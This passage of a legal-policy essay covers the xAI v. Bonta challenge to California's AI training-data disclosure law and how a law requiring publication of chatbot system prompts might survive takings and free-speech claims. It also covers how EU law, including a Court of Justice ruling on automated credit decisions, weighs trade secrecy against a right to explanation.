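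Judge Jesus Bernal denied the request on March 4, 2026. The property claim failed because xAI had not identified a particular secret. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) reported that xAI conceded in its complaint that many companies' datasets overlap, and never alleged that its own were unique or unusual in size, or that its cleaning methods were distinctive. The judge therefore did not decide whether disclosing a real secret would have been a taking.

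xAI's speech claim came closer to succeeding. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reprints much of the order's discussion of it. Judge Bernal treated the summaries as commercial speech because they help people decide which model to use. He was inclined to think them factual and uncontroversial, but he applied the *Central Hudson* test rather than *Zauderer* because the Supreme Court has seldom used *Zauderer* outside misleading advertising. He found it hard to believe that the summaries would be useless to every consumer. Still, he saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win once both sides had gathered evidence, and he noted that consumers' curiosity is not usually a sufficient reason to compel speech.

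xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit. In its opening brief, filed in May, the company called the decision "flawed from top to bottom," according to Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*. California replied in July that the summaries were "classic commercial speech," as MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026) reported. The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, which usually argues against government control of speech, supported the state. Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) explains its view that courts should apply a relaxed standard to laws that promote accurate information about commercial products.

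At the appeal hearing on November 18, 2026, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*). The court had not ruled by November 28. The duty to publish remains in force, and the district court has paused its proceedings. The appeal concerns only whether to block the law temporarily, so even a clear ruling may leave the main constitutional questions open.

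A law on prompts could be less vague, because it is easy to tell whether a company has posted the text, although legislators would have to define a system prompt carefully enough to cover the extra blocks that companies add to it. But a company's property claim would be stronger than xAI's. Fennick, for example, could give the judge its prompt under seal and point to the portion formula as exactly what the state wanted it to disclose.

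### Writing a law that could survive

Giving companies advance notice and applying the law only to future prompts would help most against a takings claim, because companies could no longer complain that the state changed the rules after they had invested. These steps would not help much against the speech claim, because a company can object to being made to speak no matter when it learns of the duty.

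Letting companies redact genuine secrets would help with both problems. Fennick could black out the 12 percent figure, and a court would be less likely to find that the law demanded more than necessary. Sokhansanj describes the redactions allowed by SB 53, California's frontier-model law, as a safety valve that reduces exposure to takings claims. To keep companies from making the final decision on redactions, a state could follow Oregon and let officials publish a claimed secret when the public interest requires it, but each such decision would invite a new lawsuit.

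A safety purpose would help most where the danger is easiest to show. A state could easily explain why parents should know that a children's chatbot has instructions not to mention helplines. For a shopping assistant, the purpose would be fair dealing. That was enough for Kansas in 1919, but it might not satisfy a judge who followed the Massachusetts tobacco decision. The state would want evidence that publication helps people, so the legislature might have to pay for an experiment before passing the law.

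The hardest choice is whether to require the full text or a label, because the two constitutional objections favor different answers. Publishing the full text requires no new statement from the company, but it reveals the entire prompt. A label such as "promotes our own products" keeps the prompt's wording secret, so it hardly raises a property question, but it makes the company describe itself in the state's words. That is harmless for sales instructions but risky for political ones, since a label such as "skeptical of the media" looks much more like the reports that failed in *X Corp. v. Bonta*.

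A company would also argue that the label makes publishing the full text unnecessary. Under *Central Hudson*, it could ask why the public needs 5,000 words about tone and formatting when one sentence would reveal the sales pitch. The state's best answer is that the company writes the label, and outsiders can check it only against the original. A judge might accept that, or might decide that showing the original to an inspector would be enough.

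A voluntary bargain would avoid most of these problems. The stalled RISE Act, for example, would give companies that publish immunity from some lawsuits. Only the government can give that benefit, so the arrangement is much more like Monsanto's pesticide registration after 1978 than a ban on selling cigarettes without an ingredient list.

### How Europe weighs secrecy against explanation

The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects property and the freedom to conduct a business, but legislators may limit both if the limits are proportionate and serve a public interest. The EU's trade-secrets directive also allows laws that, for reasons of public interest, require companies to disclose secrets to the public or to authorities. A European law requiring publication would therefore probably face one broad proportionality test instead of the separate American tests.

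The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, showed how such weighing can work in a case from Austria. A mobile phone company refused a woman a contract costing about €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The EU's data-protection law, the GDPR, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them, but Dun & Bradstreet resisted disclosing it, citing trade secrecy.

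In its ruling of February 27, 2025, the Court held that the company had to explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it had actually applied to her data. A complex formula would not be enough, but telling her how different personal data would have changed the result might be. If the company believed that the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it had to give the disputed information to the data-protection authority or a court, which would weigh the competing interests and decide how much she could see. The Court also rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret.

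The ruling could apply to a system prompt. Suppose a phone company let a chatbot decide who got a contract, and its prompt told the model to refuse anyone who had moved twice in a year. If a rejected customer asked why, the company would have to tell her that her moves had counted against her, and it could not refuse merely because the prompt was confidential. If it insisted on secrecy, a judge or official would read the instruction and decide whether she was entitled to the exact rule or only to an explanation of how it had affected her.

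This right is much narrower than a duty to publish. It belongs to the person affected by the decision and covers only automated decisions that use personal data and have legal or similarly serious effects. Suggesting a trade-in is not such a decision, so a European customer of Brightwell could not use the ruling to find out why its assistant never mentions a repairer.
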